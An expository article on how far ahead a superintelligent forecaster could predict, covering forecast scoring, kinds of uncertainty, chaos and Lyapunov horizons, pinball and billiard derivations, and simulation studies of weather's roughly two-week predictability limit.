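# How far ahead a superintelligent forecaster could predict: the evidence on the limits of foresight

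## What a prediction horizon is and what an estimate of one assumes

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in his *Essay on probabilities*, described an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of everything at a single instant. If it could also analyse all those data, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain for it, and it would see the future as it sees the past. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this. The modern version of his question is how much of the future a superintelligent forecaster could predict, and how far ahead. Such a forecaster would have reasoning and computing power far beyond any human's, but would still be subject to physical law and the limits of measurement.

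Laplace had grounds for his confidence. Edmond Halley had recognised the comet of 1682 as the one seen in 1531 and 1607, and he predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace reported that observation confirmed this. He thought the same regularity held for everything. He argued that a single molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different.

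Laplace's imagined intelligence knows the laws completely, knows the starting state exactly, and can calculate without limit. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) grants its imagined superintelligence as much reasoning ability, computing power and memory as anyone likes, and withholds only what physics forbids. This superintelligence still can't know the exact starting state, because instruments have finite precision, outside forces affect any system one tries to isolate, and heat and quantum effects add noise at small scales. It can also trust its theories only in conditions where someone has tested them. A real forecaster would run short of computing power at some point too, but assuming otherwise is useful because any limit on this superintelligence also applies to every less capable forecaster.

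### Scores, skill and the ceiling

A prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecaster can still beat a simple baseline on a given question. Some writers call it the visibility horizon. The baseline is a forecast based only on past frequencies. If it has rained on three April days in ten, the baseline for any April day is 30%. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* gives a slightly more general definition, the time at which the average quality of forecasts drops below a chosen threshold, and traces the idea to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Somebody deciding when to harvest may well need a stricter threshold than the baseline, but the baseline has the advantage of not depending on how the forecast will be used.

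A forecaster at its horizon can still use past records to say that a day in July will probably be warm, but it cannot improve on those records. In weather forecasting, the horizon has moved outwards over the decades as computers and methods have improved, so a horizon measured today applies to today's forecasters and may not apply to the best possible ones.

Measuring any of this requires a score, usually the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If half the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is off by 0.5 on every question and scores 0.25. A better-informed forecaster might sort the same questions into two equal piles and say 80% for one and 20% for the other. If the events in each pile happen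 at those rates, she is off by 0.2 four times in five and by 0.8 once in five, so she scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

Skill is the share of the baseline's error that a forecaster removes. Hers is (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.25, or 36%. If she changed her 80% forecasts to 100% and her 20% forecasts to 0%, her score would worsen to 0.20 and her skill would fall to 20%, although she knew as much as before. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score so that forecasters would do best by stating what they really believed. His example was ten forecasts of rain, and it rained three times. On today's scale, which runs from 0 to 1 rather than his 0 to 2, the forecasts scored about 0.095. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, so the skill was about 55%. Ten forecasts are far too few to show anything about the forecaster.

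The ceiling is the best accuracy that any forecaster could reach on a set of questions at a given distance. If no obtainable fact would sort the questions in the first example better than those two piles do, their ceiling is 0.16, and a superintelligent forecaster would score 0.16 too. For most kinds of question, the ceiling falls towards the baseline as the distance grows. The horizon of the best possible forecaster is the distance at which the two meet.

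A ceiling applies to a particular set of questions, and these sets differ greatly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, skilled forecasts of sports results score only about 0.04 better than a guess of 50% on everything. The corresponding gap for professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, is 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches even, but geopolitical questions can concern very unlikely events, such as the United States bombing Canada next month. Part of the larger gap therefore takes little skill to achieve. When most of the events asked about are very unlikely, guessing 50% is a much weaker baseline than past frequencies, so the gap does not measure skill in the sense defined above.

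### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The better-informed forecaster in the example still falls well short of a perfect score of zero. Part of her remaining error may come from reducible (epistemic) uncertainty, which is due to missing data or understanding. The rest comes from irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, which no feasible measurement or reasoning would remove. The standard example is when a radioactive atom will decay, at least on the usual reading of quantum mechanics.

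Most uncertainty is harder to classify as reducible or irreducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a die roll, the textbook example of chance, is deterministic given enough microscopic information and random only relative to a model that does not track those details. *Position* (2025) finds the same problem with errors caused by too simple a model. One school of thought calls these errors irreducible because more data will not remove them unless the model changes, while another calls them reducible because a better model would remove them.

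*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a constructed example. A hidden fact has two possible values, and data gathered under ordinary conditions carry no information about it, however large the sample. A single observation made under a different condition reveals it exactly. The uncertainty is due to ignorance, even though more of the usual data would never reduce it. Calling uncertainty "reducible" is therefore incomplete without saying by what means, and the definition of irreducible uncertainty depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". This matters more for a superintelligent forecaster than for a statistician with a fixed dataset, because the forecaster might design new instruments and experiments and look where nobody has looked.

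A single forecast also does not show which kind of uncertainty it contains. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads may know that the coin is fair. Or they may know only that it came from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. One flip cannot distinguish these cases, because heads is equally likely in both.

Two flips of the same coin can show whether a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance knows the coin is fair or just doesn't know its bias. If the coin is known to be fair, a head on the first flip leaves the forecast for the second at 50%. Suppose instead that the coin comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The forecast for the first flip is still 50%, but a head makes it much more likely that the coin favors heads, so the forecast for the second flip should rise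 to 82%. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to train AI models. The model predicts pairs of independent answers to the same query and is given the first answer when it predicts the second. If the model is well calibrated, the first answer improves its second forecast only when it was uncertain about the true probabilities, so the size of the change in its forecast measures that uncertainty.

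Historical events can seldom be repeated. If a forecaster gave the winner of an election a 60% chance, the result alone can't show whether the election was a real toss-up or the forecaster missed a decisive fact. Experiments that run the same social process many times are valuable because they help separate chance from missing knowledge. But they do this only relative to the conditions the runs share. If two runs differ in a starting detail that nobody recorded, its effects will look like chance, although a closer look might have caught it.

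### Chaos and the horizon formula

Laplace's molecule of air and his comet differ in how chaotic they are, which he did not consider. Chaos is the exponential growth of small differences between starting states. A chaotic system can follow laws that involve no chance, but a forecaster who knows those laws perfectly will still go wrong if their estimate of the starting state is slightly off. Heninger and Johnson reply to Laplace that exact knowledge of the present might allow exact prediction, but a forecast based on approximate knowledge does not stay approximately right for long.

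How long, roughly, follows from a short calculation. Call the initial error δ. In a chaotic system it grows after a time t to about δ multiplied by e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, known as the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that one can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. The formula thus counts how many such growth steps separate the initial error from the tolerable one and multiplies by the length of a step.

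Suppose the Lyapunov time is one day and the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error. The horizon is then ln(1,000), or about 6.9 days. Making the instrument a thousand times more precise would extend the horizon to 13.8 days, and a further thousandfold improvement would extend it to 20.7. Halving the error growth rate, λ, would double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system, and a forecaster who only observes the system cannot change it. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, concludes that λ basically determines the horizon and that the initial and tolerable errors matter only weakly. This is the mathematical basis for the suspicion that intelligence has diminishing returns. The research group AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to pinball.

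Boffetta and colleagues also warn that the formula is too naive for any realistic system. One reason is that λ is an average, and errors grow faster from some starting states than from others. In one setting of a three-equation system due to Lorenz, the average horizon was 10.8 time units, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. In another setting, where errors grow in bursts, the average was 8.2 and the standard deviation about 4.4, so the horizon from some starting states was several times as long as from others. A forecaster that could recognise the states with longer horizons would know when it could predict further ahead.

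The other reason is that the formula strictly applies only to very small errors, and errors often grow fastest in parts of the system that nobody is asking about. For example, an asteroid may move chaotically between two planets. If the asteroid's faint pull on the planets is included, all three bodies form a single chaotic system, and the formula gives the planets the same short horizon as the asteroid, which is clearly wrong if the asteroid is light. In a simple model of this kind, Boffetta and colleagues show that the error in the chaotic part soon reaches its maximum and then affects the regular part only as weak noise. The horizon for the regular part then grows with the inverse square of the strength of the link, so a link ten times weaker gives a horizon a hundred times longer. The atmosphere behaves somewhat similarly. Small convective motions amplify errors very fast, yet large weather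 patterns can be forecast for about ten days. *Predictability in the large* states the general rule that small features usually become unpredictable sooner than large ones. A Lyapunov time taken from the smallest and fastest motions can therefore badly understate how far ahead a forecaster can answer a coarser question.

### What an estimate of the horizon assumes

Estimates of the horizon that seem to contradict each other often rest on different assumptions about the forecaster and the question. The most obvious assumption is about what the forecaster can measure. An estimate depends heavily on whether the forecaster has only the public record, every sensor and document now in existence, or any instrument that physics allows. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) notes that a superintelligence could infer more from surviving traces than people can, but could not recover information that no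 longer exists.

Computing power is a separate matter, because a forecaster who knows a system's rules still has to work out what they lead to. In chess, the rules and the position are fully known, so measurement is not a problem. Still, according to *The Structure of Opacity*, the strongest chess model that plays without searching ahead, a neural network trained on a top engine's evaluations, plays worse than that engine. Some processes may have no shortcut, meaning that the only way to learn the result is to work through every step. It is generally hard to prove that a given process is one of them, so a process with no known shortcut may still have one.

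Most of the mathematics assumes a forecaster that only watches. Boffetta and colleagues say that they place the observer outside the system, which avoids the problem of an observer having to predict itself. A forecaster that can act on the system can bring about what it predicts, as anyone who controls the thermostat can forecast the temperature of a room. Chaos can even help, because small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so a forecaster can steer it with them if it knows the state precisely enough and can keep correcting. But this success is partly control, so it is weak evidence of how far ahead the same forecaster could predict without intervening.

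An estimate for a forecaster that keeps its predictions secret may not hold for one that announces them, because a forecast can change what people do. A published market forecast can move the market, and a political forecast can change who turns out to vote, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather.

The last assumption, which probably causes the most confusion, is how fine-grained the question is. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day ten years from now better than they could from the historical records for that date. The average July temperature there over the coming decade is much easier to forecast, because the hot and cold days largely cancel out. However, Heninger and Johnson point out that while the statistics of a chaotic system are predictable in relatively simple cases, in others they drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

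Human affairs show the same contrast. Who wins a national election in twenty years depends on who is still alive and willing to stand, who gets through each earlier contest, and a final count that a small shift in votes may reverse. The country's population in that year depends on millions of births and deaths, none of which matters much on its own, and a large share of the people who will be counted are already alive. Short of a catastrophe or a great wave of migration, a forecaster can get fairly close. But easy questions also have strong baselines, and a superintelligent forecaster might do only a little better than someone who extends the population curve with a ruler.

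If a forecast reliably beats its baseline at some distance, the horizon for that question is at least that far out. Failure at that distance shows only that the forecasters who tried could not do it with the data they had. An upper bound on the horizon requires an argument that covers every possible forecaster, and that argument holds only for the measurements, powers and questions it assumes.

### Two views of what remains unpredicted

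On the chaos-dominated view, most of what forecasters miss is impossible to predict, because differences too small to measure grow until they determine the outcome. If this view is right, more intelligence would add little foresight.

On the detail-heavy view, most forecasting errors come from missing facts and regularities that people could find but haven't yet gathered or understood. If so, a forecaster with more intelligence and more data could predict a good deal further ahead than anyone does now.

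## Derivations from physics: how fast small errors grow

Some systems have rules simple enough that a person can work out a prediction horizon with pencil and paper. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, chose a simplified version of pinball. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them at constant speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible, and so needs to know where it will go next.

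Suppose two balls travel towards a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike its surface at points that face in slightly different directions. The difference between those directions is an angle of at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so turning the surface by some angle turns the outgoing path by twice as much. After the bounce, the two paths therefore diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. The balls then cross a gap of at least L, and when they reach the next disk the distance between them is at least

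d × 2L/R

With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, and glancing hits multiply it by more. Heninger assumes that the player knows the ball's starting velocity exactly, and any error in that velocity would make prediction even harder.

Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the diameter of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of the next disk would miss it. He concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces, because nobody can set or know its starting position more precisely than the width of an atom.

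This last step is weaker than the geometry. Heninger bases it on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its momentum must be. The effect shrinks as mass grows, and for a heavy ball it is far smaller than an atom. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate that quantum mechanics leaves an uncertainty of at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m in the aim of a billiard ball, about two million times less than an atom's width. An error of that size, growing fivefold per bounce, reaches 2 cm after about 21 bounces. Heninger's 12 bounces is therefore the limit for a forecaster with atom-scale precision, which is already far better than any pinball machine allows. Heat keeps the atoms of the ball and the disks in motion, so the real limit, though low in either case, may well be closer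 to 12 than to 21.

Treating the ball as a quantum object from the start would not help, according to an argument that Heninger sketches but does not work out in detail. The wave that describes the ball follows the ordinary path, but its width grows at the same rate as the ordinary error, and after a dozen or so bounces it covers most of the table. Vastola (2020), in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?*, notes that the equation for this wave does not magnify small errors, so a forecaster who knew the wave approximately could keep predicting it approximately. But nobody can observe the wave directly, and even a perfect forecast of it would give only the probability of finding the ball in each place.

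### Logarithmic returns to precision

A player who can place the ball to within 1 mm can predict about two bounces, since 1 mm × 25 is 2.5 cm. Atomic precision is ten million times better but adds only ten bounces, because each bounce multiplies the error by five and ten million is roughly 5¹⁰. By the horizon formula, each equal extension of a forecast in any chaotic system requires multiplying the precision by the same factor. Heninger and Johnson call such returns logarithmic. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with sharper cameras and better-made boards might outdo people at predicting the ball after eight bounces. That would require knowing the starting position to within about 60 nanometres, and eight bounces is still four short of his ceiling.

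Guinn applied the same reasoning to superintelligence in general in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In his main example, an object's position each second is the square of its position a second earlier, minus 1.9. If the object starts at 0.5 m and the forecaster's measurement is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰ m, the forecast holds for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to 74 seconds. Guinn also considers a measurement accurate to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ m, which he takes to be the smallest length that can be measured. This is over 10²⁵ times as precise as the first measurement and makes the forecast horizon 3.14 times as long. In his second example, three bodies attract one another by gravity, and the same improvement extends the horizon from 1,865 seconds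 to 10,394, a factor of 5.6.

Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning, and that accurate forecasts of human-scale events may be impossible beyond a few minutes, hours or days. His evidence doesn't support such general conclusions. The 49 seconds in the first example come from his decision to update the position once a second. If he had updated it once a year, the same arithmetic would have given 49 years. Only the relationship between precision and time carries over to other systems, and turning it into a forecasting limit requires knowing how fast errors grow in each system.

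The other half of Guinn's paper is about computing power. He had the chess program Stockfish choose moves in 100 unfinished games, and compared its choices after shorter searches with those it made after examining 2³⁴ positions, or about 17 billion, which took around four hours. Searching 8 million positions matched the long search's choices about as often as searching a billion did. But Guinn also estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. Similarly, he says a machine that can predict the market five seconds before its rivals can dominate trading. A forecaster that is only "marginally better," in Guinn's phrase, can therefore gain a large advantage from a slightly longer horizon.

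### Disturbances from outside

A forecaster who knew every starting position exactly would still go wrong if it left out a force. In 1978 the physicist Michael Berry calculated how weak a neglected force could be and still ruin a prediction. He used gravity because nothing can block it, so every object in the universe pulls slightly on every other. The neglected pull shifts a ball a tiny amount before its next collision, and the collisions then magnify the shift, as on Heninger's table.

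A person standing next to a billiard table can disturb the balls enough to make their motion uncertain. *The Structure of Opacity* reports that, on Berry's figures, this happens after six or seven collisions. Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007), which takes the calculation from Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan*, puts it at the ninth impact for a person weighing less than 150 pounds.

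For gas molecules, the disturbance can be a single electron at the edge of the visible universe. *The Structure of Opacity* gives about 50 collisions before prediction fails, as does *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023), which repeats Berry's calculation. Course notes by the physicist Hammett give about 60. Anecdote gives 56 but applies the figure to billiard balls, probably by mistake, since the other accounts are all about gas molecules. The number depends on the assumed sizes and distances, and on how large an error counts as failure.

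*Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* also calculates the effect of a butterfly flapping its wings in the Andromeda galaxy. Its gravitational pull makes the direction of an air molecule on Earth completely uncertain after about 30 collisions. An electron at the edge of the visible universe has far less mass and is thousands of times further away, yet its pull has the same effect after only about 20 more collisions. An air molecule collides about once every billionth of a second, so even the electron needs only about 50 billionths of a second.

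Berry's calculation shows that a forecaster can't avoid the problem by sealing off the system it cares about and measuring only what is inside. In Berry's example, it would also have to know where everything else in the universe is, and much of that information cannot reach it in time. *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025) gives a simpler example that involves no chaos. If a huge electromagnetic pulse will reach Earth in two days, nobody here can know about it yet, because no signal travels faster than the pulse. Vastola adds that a forecaster inside the universe also has finite memory and speed. A prediction is useless if working it out takes longer than waiting for the event.

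### How soon quantum uncertainty becomes visible

Albrecht and Phillips used the same geometry to model several systems as collections of colliding balls. They started each system with the smallest uncertainty that quantum mechanics allows and counted the collisions until the uncertainty was as large as a ball's radius, at which point it is unclear which ball will take part in the next collision. In their formula, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where l is the average distance a ball travels between collisions and r is its radius. The growth factors below follow from the sizes and distances they assumed.

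| System | Growth per collision | Smallest starting uncertainty | Collisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | about 4,250 times | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ m | fewer than 1 |
| Water at body temperature | about 4.6 times | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | fewer than 1 |
| Billiards | about 70 times | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 5 times | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 25 |

In air, the starting uncertainty is already about 18 times the radius of a molecule, so nobody could predict which molecule a given one will hit next. Billiard balls are heavy enough to start with a tiny uncertainty, but their errors grow quickly because they travel far for their size between collisions. Bumper cars are heavier and more crowded, and their errors grow fivefold per collision, as on Heninger's pinball table. At the speeds Albrecht and Phillips assume, quantum uncertainty would take 8 seconds to become visible in billiards and 100 seconds in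 bumper cars, if nothing slowed down and nobody steered the cars.

Albrecht and Phillips argue from this that every successful practical use of probability, including the coin toss, traces back to quantum uncertainty. The nerve signals that control the hand vary in timing by about a thousandth of a second. They attribute this to the random motion of molecules in the surrounding fluid, which by their calculations is quantum in origin. For a coin 1 cm across, tossed at ordinary speed, the resulting uncertainty is about half a turn, enough to change heads into tails. They offer this as a plausibility argument and accept that they have probably left out significant factors. If they are right, no forecaster, however intelligent, could predict the result before the hand moves. A forecaster watching the coin in the air could do much better, although it would still have to guess when the coin would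 be caught.

Berry calls the claim that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty misleading in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (2001). His example is Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn that tumbles chaotically. Berry calculates that if Hyperion were completely isolated, quantum effects would begin to suppress the chaos after about 37 years, and the tumbling would settle into a more regular motion. But sunlight striking the moon destroys these quantum effects almost at once, so the chaos continues. Berry's objection concerns the source of the unpredictability, and it doesn't make Hyperion's orientation any easier to predict.

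### Slow chaos

Hyperion turns about once every five days, but the Lyapunov time of its tumbling is about 100 days. Measuring its position and spin a thousand times more precisely would add about 690 days to the forecast, while the same improvement on the pinball table adds about four bounces. Each gain is the Lyapunov time multiplied by the natural logarithm of 1,000, so the gains differ only because the Lyapunov times do.

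The Lyapunov time is far longer for the planets, and the astronomer Jacques Laskar put it at about five million years for the inner ones. A thousandfold gain in precision would therefore extend the forecast by some 35 million years. At a steady rate, an error the size of the Planck length would take a little over 100 Lyapunov times, or about half a billion years, to grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Chaos does limit forecasts of the solar system, but it does not prevent anyone from predicting where Mars will be next century.

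*Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026) makes a comparable estimate for a comet that drifts past distant stars. The comet has about 50 such encounters in a billion years, and each one bends its path only slightly. Its smallest possible quantum uncertainty still grows to about the Earth–Sun distance after some 30 encounters, which take around 600 million years. Billiard balls need eight collisions, so the number of steps is modest in both cases, but each step takes vastly longer for the comet.

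Gravity can also produce motion that is much harder to predict. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen reported in 2020 that some groups of three bodies are so unstable that even Planck-length precision is not enough to retrace their motion. How far ahead a system governed only by gravity can be predicted therefore depends heavily on how its bodies are arranged.

### What remains predictable

All of these calculations concern exact positions, but other properties of a chaotic system can stay predictable for much longer. The ball on Heninger's table keeps a constant speed, so a forecaster can state its speed after a thousand bounces without knowing where it is. The mathematics magazine Plus notes that even when it may be impossible to say where a billiard ball will be after some time, one can accurately predict what share of its time it will spend in each part of the table. The temperature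 and pressure of a gas are averages over an enormous number of molecules, so they stay predictable even though the individual molecules become unpredictable almost at once.

Hammett's course notes apply this to the weather. Butterflies flapping their wings can't make it snow in New York in July, but they can shift the rain from 30 July to 28 July, or make it rain on six days that month instead of seven. A forecaster can still predict the range of likely outcomes after losing the ability to predict the order and timing of events.

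A forecast of this kind does not necessarily show skill, because the baseline may already contain it. The object in Guinn's one-line example always stays between −2 and 2, and he notes that one could learn this by watching it with quite crude instruments. More precise measurement adds almost nothing. Likewise, a long record of play on a billiard table gives the share of time the ball spends in each region about as well as any theory could. Understanding the physics helps most when there is no such record. On a table of a new shape, for example, a forecaster could use the physics to work out these shares before anyone has played on it. If a superintelligent forecaster has a large advantage in predicting chaotic systems far ahead, it seems most likely to be in cases like this, where there is no past record.

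The pinball table can also illustrate Heninger and Johnson's two exceptions, in which even statistical predictions fail. They call the first non-stationary chaos. It would occur if every hit moved the disks a little, so that the record of the first thousand bounces became a poor guide to the next thousand. The second, multistable chaos, could occur if the table had two separate groups of disks and the ball stayed for good in whichever group it entered first. If the ball's path to the entrance is chaotic, nobody can predict which group's statistics will apply.

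Much practical forecasting depends on ignoring detail. An engineer can model a gas by its temperature and pressure only because the statistics of its molecules are reliable. When a system's statistics are unreliable, Heninger and Johnson argue, a simple large-scale model may not exist, and the forecaster has to follow the system at a finer scale, where errors grow again. Even then, some patterns can survive, such as the fairly regular way energy divides between large and small swirls in a turbulent fluid. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed, but they don't think it could recover the details that chaos has erased.

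### From pinball to other events

Each of these derivations sets an upper bound on the horizon for one detailed question about one system. Extending the bound to another event requires showing that the event depends on the chaotic detail and that the errors keep growing from the small scale to the scale of the event. Heninger and Johnson question whether the second condition holds in the human brain. Some nerve cells can behave chaotically, but errors that grow inside a cell might die out at some larger, non-chaotic stage before they affect what a person does. A lottery machine full of tumbling balls is designed to meet both conditions. Nobody has carried out a derivation like Heninger's for a war or an election, and it's hard to see what the equations would be.

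How far ahead anyone can predict a game of pinball depends on what they are trying to predict. Good players consistently beat poor ones, although none of them can predict the ball's path among the disks for long. Heninger explains that professionals mostly avoid that part of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score well and return it to them. This is partly control rather than prediction, and *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* similarly argues that a machine could outsmart humanity despite the limits chaos places on its forecasts. But even a spectator who controls nothing may be able to name the likely winner of a match from the players' records, though the match will last for thousands of bounces and no forecaster could say where the ball will be after the next twenty-five.

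## Simulation experiments: how far ahead weather can be known

The atmosphere is far too complicated for a pencil-and-paper derivation like Heninger's, but meteorologists can use simulations to measure how quickly forecast errors grow. In an identical-twin experiment, they run a weather model twice from very slightly different starting states. Both runs follow the same equations, so any difference between them comes from the small change at the start. At first the two weather maps look identical. Once they differ as much as two maps picked at random from the same time of year, the forecast has lost all its value, because knowing the first run no longer helps predict the second.

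Weather is the best-measured case of limited foresight, largely because researchers can run this experiment and forecasters check their models against the actual weather every day.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, distinguish two horizons. The practical horizon is how far ahead forecasters can predict with today's models and data. The intrinsic horizon is how far ahead they could predict with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect starting data. Meteorologists usually measure the practical horizon by correlating predicted and actual departures from the normal pressure pattern about five kilometres up. They count a forecast as useful while the correlation is at least 0.6. By this test, the best forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts are useful up to about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days thirty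 years earlier. Forecasts of tropical storms have improved even more. In 2016, five-day forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

The correlation threshold of 0.6 is a stricter test than beating past averages. A forecast at that threshold, scaled toward the average by the right amount, still has 36% less squared error than a forecast of past averages, so forecasts keep some skill for a while after day ten.

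### Lorenz's converging series

The idea of a two-week limit on weather forecasts predates the best argument for it. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the idea to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. But exponential growth alone sets no fixed limit, because each time the starting error was halved, the forecast would extend another five days.

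In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere might be harder to predict. Weather features range from gusts a few metres across to storm systems that span thousands of kilometres, and errors grow faster in the smaller features. An error in a gust soon disturbs features about twice as large, which then disturb features twice as large again, and so on until the error reaches the storm systems.

The total time depends on how quickly the steps get shorter towards the bottom. In turbulent air, the speed of a swirl is roughly proportional to the cube root of its size. A swirl an eighth as wide moves at half the speed, so it turns over in a quarter of the time. In general, the growth time is proportional to the size to the power 2/3, and halving the size multiplies the growth time by (1/2)^(2/3), or about 0.63. If errors at the largest scale have a growth time τ, an error that starts at an infinitely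 small scale spoils the largest scale after

T = τ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ

The infinite series has a finite sum, so the forecast of the largest weather systems fails after about 2.7 τ, however small the features a forecaster can observe.

Suppose the largest systems are 5,000 km across and τ is five days. The table gives the horizon for a forecaster who observes everything perfectly down to a given size but nothing smaller. In the middle column, each step up in scale takes five days. In the right-hand column, the steps take less time at smaller scales, as Lorenz's argument requires.

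| Smallest feature observed | Horizon if every step takes five days | Horizon if steps shrink with size |
|---|---|---|
| 625 km | 15 days | 10.1 days |
| 160 km | 25 days | 12.2 days |
| 5 km | 50 days | 13.4 days |
| 5 m | 100 days | 13.5 days |

When errors grow faster at smaller scales, observing every swirl down to 5 m instead of 5 km extends the forecast by only about three hours. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, forecast range grows with the logarithm of precision, so better data always extends it a little.

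In real air the series stops, because friction smooths out swirls smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size, errors grow in the ordinary chaotic way, so the limit is not strictly absolute and more precision can still extend the forecast. But with the numbers above, the growth time at one millimetre is about 0.15 seconds, so a further thousandfold gain in precision would add only about one second.

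Lorenz's argument depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small motions. Zhang and colleagues explain that growth times shrink with size only if the energy falls off slowly enough towards small scales. If it falls off very steeply, Lorenz's model gives no limit. Selz and Craig (2026) write in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that the real atmosphere's energy falls off steeply at large scales and more slowly below about 400 km. The factor of 2.7 is therefore only illustrative, but the series still converges, because convergence depends on the small scales. Vonich and Hakim add that Lorenz's model left out some of the processes that feed and dampen real storms, a criticism he later accepted. His argument shows how a fixed limit can arise, but locating that limit requires a realistic model.

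### Tests of the two-week limit

Selz and Craig describe three stages in which tiny errors grow in detailed simulations. The errors first grow in storm clouds, where water vapour condenses and releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds no longer match between two runs that began almost identically. The differences then spread outwards from the clouds, partly as waves in the surrounding air. Finally, they grow along with the large weather systems, and after about two weeks even planet-sized patterns have diverged.

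To measure the limit, Zhang and colleagues used the European Centre's own forecasting model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 km wide. They chose six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, and ran ten 20-day simulations from each, with starting states that differed by as much as meteorologists' real uncertainty about the atmosphere. They then repeated the runs with differences a tenth as large. They also ran one pair of simulations on an American model with 3 km cells, which are small enough to represent large storm clouds directly.

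In early January 2016, a severe cold spell hit northern Europe. One of the runs with smaller starting differences, begun 15 days earlier, had slightly mild weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States, where the real temperatures were normal or a little warm. The runs from that date had started almost identically, but by then they looked nearly like random samples of the season's weather. Zhang and colleagues estimate that starting data ten times better would extend the present ten-day forecast range by up to five days, and by much less for small features such as thunderstorms. Fuqing Zhang said in Penn State's announcement that his team believed it had found the limit, at about two weeks on average.

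Five extra days would make a forecast for day ten roughly as good as today's forecast for day five. A superintelligent forecaster could therefore be far more useful than today's weather services without predicting much further ahead.

Ordinary chaos would also have produced a gain from a tenfold improvement, so that result alone does not confirm Lorenz's argument. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, reduced the starting error much further. They simulated 31 days from each of 12 starting dates between October 2016 and September 2017, using a global model with 40 km cells. They set the starting error at 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of its current size, with five runs at each level. Perfect starting data extended the forecast range by four to five days. Cutting the error by 90% was enough to reach the limit, and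 further cuts brought little benefit.

This is good evidence for a fixed limit. In ordinary chaos, a hundredfold improvement from 10% to 0.1% would add twice as many days as the first tenfold one. The actual gain is far smaller because a different process takes over. At today's error levels, errors grow mainly in large, dry movements of air. Once the starting error falls to about a tenth of its present size, the faster growth in clouds becomes more important. Selz and colleagues conclude that clouds set the ultimate limit even though, on average, they do little to limit forecasts now. The science magazine Eos likewise reports that the butterfly effect, the popular name for this rapid growth of tiny errors, is not what limits current forecasts, because measurement errors are still too large for it to matter much.

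Other experiments put the limit somewhat later. Vonich and Hakim report that in twin runs with fine grids, including one in Judt's *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (2018), errors level off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Part of the gap comes from how the limit is defined, since a forecast stops being useful some time before its errors stop growing.

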